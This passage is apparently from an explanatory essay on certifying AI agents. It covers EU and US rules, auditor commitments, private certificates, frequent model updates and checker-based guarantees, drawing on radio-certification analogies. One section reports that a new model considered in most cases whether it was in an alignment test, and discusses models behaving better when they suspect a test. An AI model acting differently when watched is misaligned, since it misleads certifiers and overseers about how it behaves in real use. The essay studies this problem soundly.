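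An agent that books flights would normally fall outside the high-risk category and need no conformity assessment. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but doesn't require anyone's approval before release.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to make such terms checkable. Without them, two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products, because the standards were not ready.

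The United States has relied mostly on voluntary testing. In May 2026, companies including Google and Microsoft agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order in June created a framework for the government to vet models for up to a month before release. The government cannot use the framework to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the framework by August but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), so a bank that hears a model has been through this review doesn't know what the testers looked for.

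Some states have gone further. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's law carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These laws govern what developers publish and report, and complying with them does not certify any particular agent.

### The auditors due by 31 December

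Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to bring in outside auditors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies must also monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and that an independent committee of each board must review the results. President Trump called these commitments "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce them.

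*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place. Auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can usually find a lenient one. The CBRS rules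 also let Nokia choose its test laboratory, but the FCC reviewed the results and decided whether to certify.

Lawsuits may matter more than the accord's terms. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse OpenAI. If courts agree, developers will have a financial reason to want thorough audits, though courts act only after the harm.

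### Private certificates for agents

Private schemes deal more directly with agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves technical tests of AI agents. Desai says testers repeat those tests every quarter.

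The market is growing quickly. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in early November that it had become an accredited assessor for AIUC-1. Two weeks later, BlackLine said its product was the first agent platform for financial operations to earn the certificate, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). These announcements show that companies want certificates, but they give no evidence that certified agents cause less harm.

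Other certificates cover organisations. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that another accounting firm is now accredited to certify companies under an international standard for managing AI. A company can manage AI well and still run an agent with a faulty refund rule, so a customer has to check which kind of certificate a supplier holds.

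A private certifier cannot fine anyone or order an agent to stop. Its power comes from customers who refuse to buy without the certificate. That may work for a bank choosing accounting software, but it does little for a website that an uncertified agent visits uninvited.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on Congress to require risk assessments, outside tests and on-site evaluators for developers of the most powerful models. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

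Critics suspect self-interest. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

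The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of testing over far more sales than a small one can. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training. How much the plan would protect large companies from competition depends on which developers it covers and who pays for the tests.

Another objection is practical. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), a sceptical review written before Amodei's essay, considers testing a model before it helps build its successor. Lorica finds this more workable than a pause, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Radar regulators could rely on receiver measurements, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a model that helps with research.

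Even if Congress adopted the plan, it would probably do little to certify everyday agents. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes an earlier confidential draft from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm from an agent that leaks a company's customer list or overloads a ticket website would usually fall far below those thresholds.

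### Models that change every few weeks

The FCC certifies CBRS databases for five years, and certificates issued by outside bodies under the EU AI Act can last four or five years. But large developers may release a new model every few weeks.

Suppose a certified agent gets a new model every six weeks and its assessor repeats the tests every 13 weeks, which is frequent by the standards of radio. New models arrive in weeks six and 12, so by the next test the agent will have spent seven of the 13 weeks running on models the assessor has never tested.

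The EU rules require a new assessment after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change in the system's purpose. A provider can describe some future changes and have them assessed at the start. This works for a change with predictable effects, such as a new spending limit. A provider can also plan to replace the model, but it cannot know in advance how the replacement will behave.

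A company can avoid surprises by keeping one version of a model for as long as the developer offers it. The certificate then stays accurate, but the company misses improvements, including better resistance to planted instructions.

Repeating the tests is more realistic for agents than it was for radios. The engineers who updated Wi-Fi firmware usually had no equipment to simulate radar, while an agent's tests are mostly software. Sankar and colleagues ran about 4,170 simulated customer-service conversations to test LeanGuard. A certifier could require similar tests before each new model goes into service, and leave slower work, such as reviewing the tools and policies by hand, for a yearly inspection.

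### Tests that differ from real use

Frequent tests help only if they resemble the agent's work. Some 5 GHz devices passed a test with one fixed radar signal and then missed real radars. An agent faces far more variety than a radar detector. NOMOS, for example, blocked far more of an agent's legitimate work on Slack tasks than on travel tasks.

A certificate should therefore name the tasks, tools and languages that the tests covered. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow audit for approval of the whole system. An agent certified for refunds in English might behave differently when handling insurance claims in Spanish.

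The FCC improved its radar test by adding random pulse patterns, and a certifier could keep some test cases secret and replace them after each test. It could also draw new cases from recordings of real conversations, but these contain private information and rarely include the unusual events that cause the worst harm. Test writers would have to invent those cases, and could miss some they didn't think of.

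### Models that recognise a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, one new model considered whether it was in an alignment test. This doesn't prove that the model acted differently. But if models behave better when they suspect a test, certifiers will underestimate how often the models break rules in use. More tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

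Engineers could check radios against a real radar that no airport depended on. An equally realistic trial for an agent may need real customers and real money, so a failure could harm someone. A company could limit the harm by starting with small payments and having employees confirm each one, but the model may detect these unusual precautions.

Certifiers can remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as invented company names, and compare its test results with records of its later work. If an agent breaks a rule in one in 10,000 tests but one in 500 real conversations, either the tests are too easy or the model behaves differently when tested. Either way, the certifier has grounds to suspend the certificate. To make this comparison, the certifier needs access to the company's records after certification.

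### Could a certifier ignore the model?

Certifying only the checker and its policies is one answer to all three difficulties. With CoRaL, SRI proposed much the same for radios. A payment limit applies whichever model initiates the payment, and whether or not that model detects that it is being tested. The company could therefore replace its model every week and keep its certificate.

The reply works for rules about individual actions and their order, because a proof like LeanGuard's doesn't depend on the model. The proof holds only if the evidence is accurate and every call passes through the checker. Those conditions depend on the deployed system, so a certifier has to inspect that system as well as the checker and the policy.

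Other updates can still cause problems. If a payment company renames the "amount" field in its tool, a badly written rule may no longer find the number it should limit. If someone gives the agent a new tool, the checker needs an accurate description of what that tool can change. Even if a certificate remains valid when the model changes, it should be suspended when the tools, the policy or the code that supplies the evidence changes, until someone has checked the change.

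Certification also depends on a model if the policy relies on a second model's judgement. A rule that uses a model to check whether an email contains customer data can give a different result after a developer updates that model, so the certifier would have to retest it after each update.

For a shop's refund agent, an honest certificate of this kind might read:

> Version 3 of this checker, with version 12 of the shop's policy, will pay no refund above $500 and none without the customer's confirmation. This applies to the six listed tools and assumes that the shop's order records are correct.

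That promise is valuable, and a proof can support much of it. But an agent could satisfy the certificate and still grant undeserved refunds, refuse valid ones, give false information about the shop's terms, or fail to answer the customer at all. A shop that cares about those failures still has to test the model and monitor what it does.

### Agents without a responsible maker

Certification also depends on somebody applying for the certificate and losing something if it is withdrawn. Both are less certain with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to download. A certifier could test a published file and identify it by a hash of its contents. But a user can retrain the model, which changes the file and possibly the model's behaviour, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

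The EU AI Act partly covers this case. Its definition of a provider includes individuals, and someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take over the provider's duties. Open-source systems are exempt from most of the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under certain bans and transparency duties. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes are also exempt from the duties that apply to business users. A student who builds an agent to buy concert tickets would probably need no conformity assessment. The White House accord would not cover the student either, because it binds only six companies.

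Radio law makes a similar allowance. US rules let a person build up to five unlicensed devices for personal use without FCC approval, if they aren't built from a kit or marketed. The builder must still avoid causing harmful interference. The exemption is tolerable because five home-made radios can disturb only the area around them. A hobbyist's agent isn't limited in this way, because its owner can run 5,000 copies on rented computers and send them all to one website.

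Requiring certificates from every hobbyist would be hard to enforce and would burden many people whose agents do no harm. It is more practical to put the certified checker in front of the tool. A bank can check payment requests before carrying them out, and a cloud company can do the same for commands to delete data. A regulator can identify, inspect and fine both businesses, and their checkers apply the same limits to a large company's agent and one that a student built at home. The bank would still see only the payment request, so it could enforce a payment limit but could not tell whether a web page had tricked the agent into paying.
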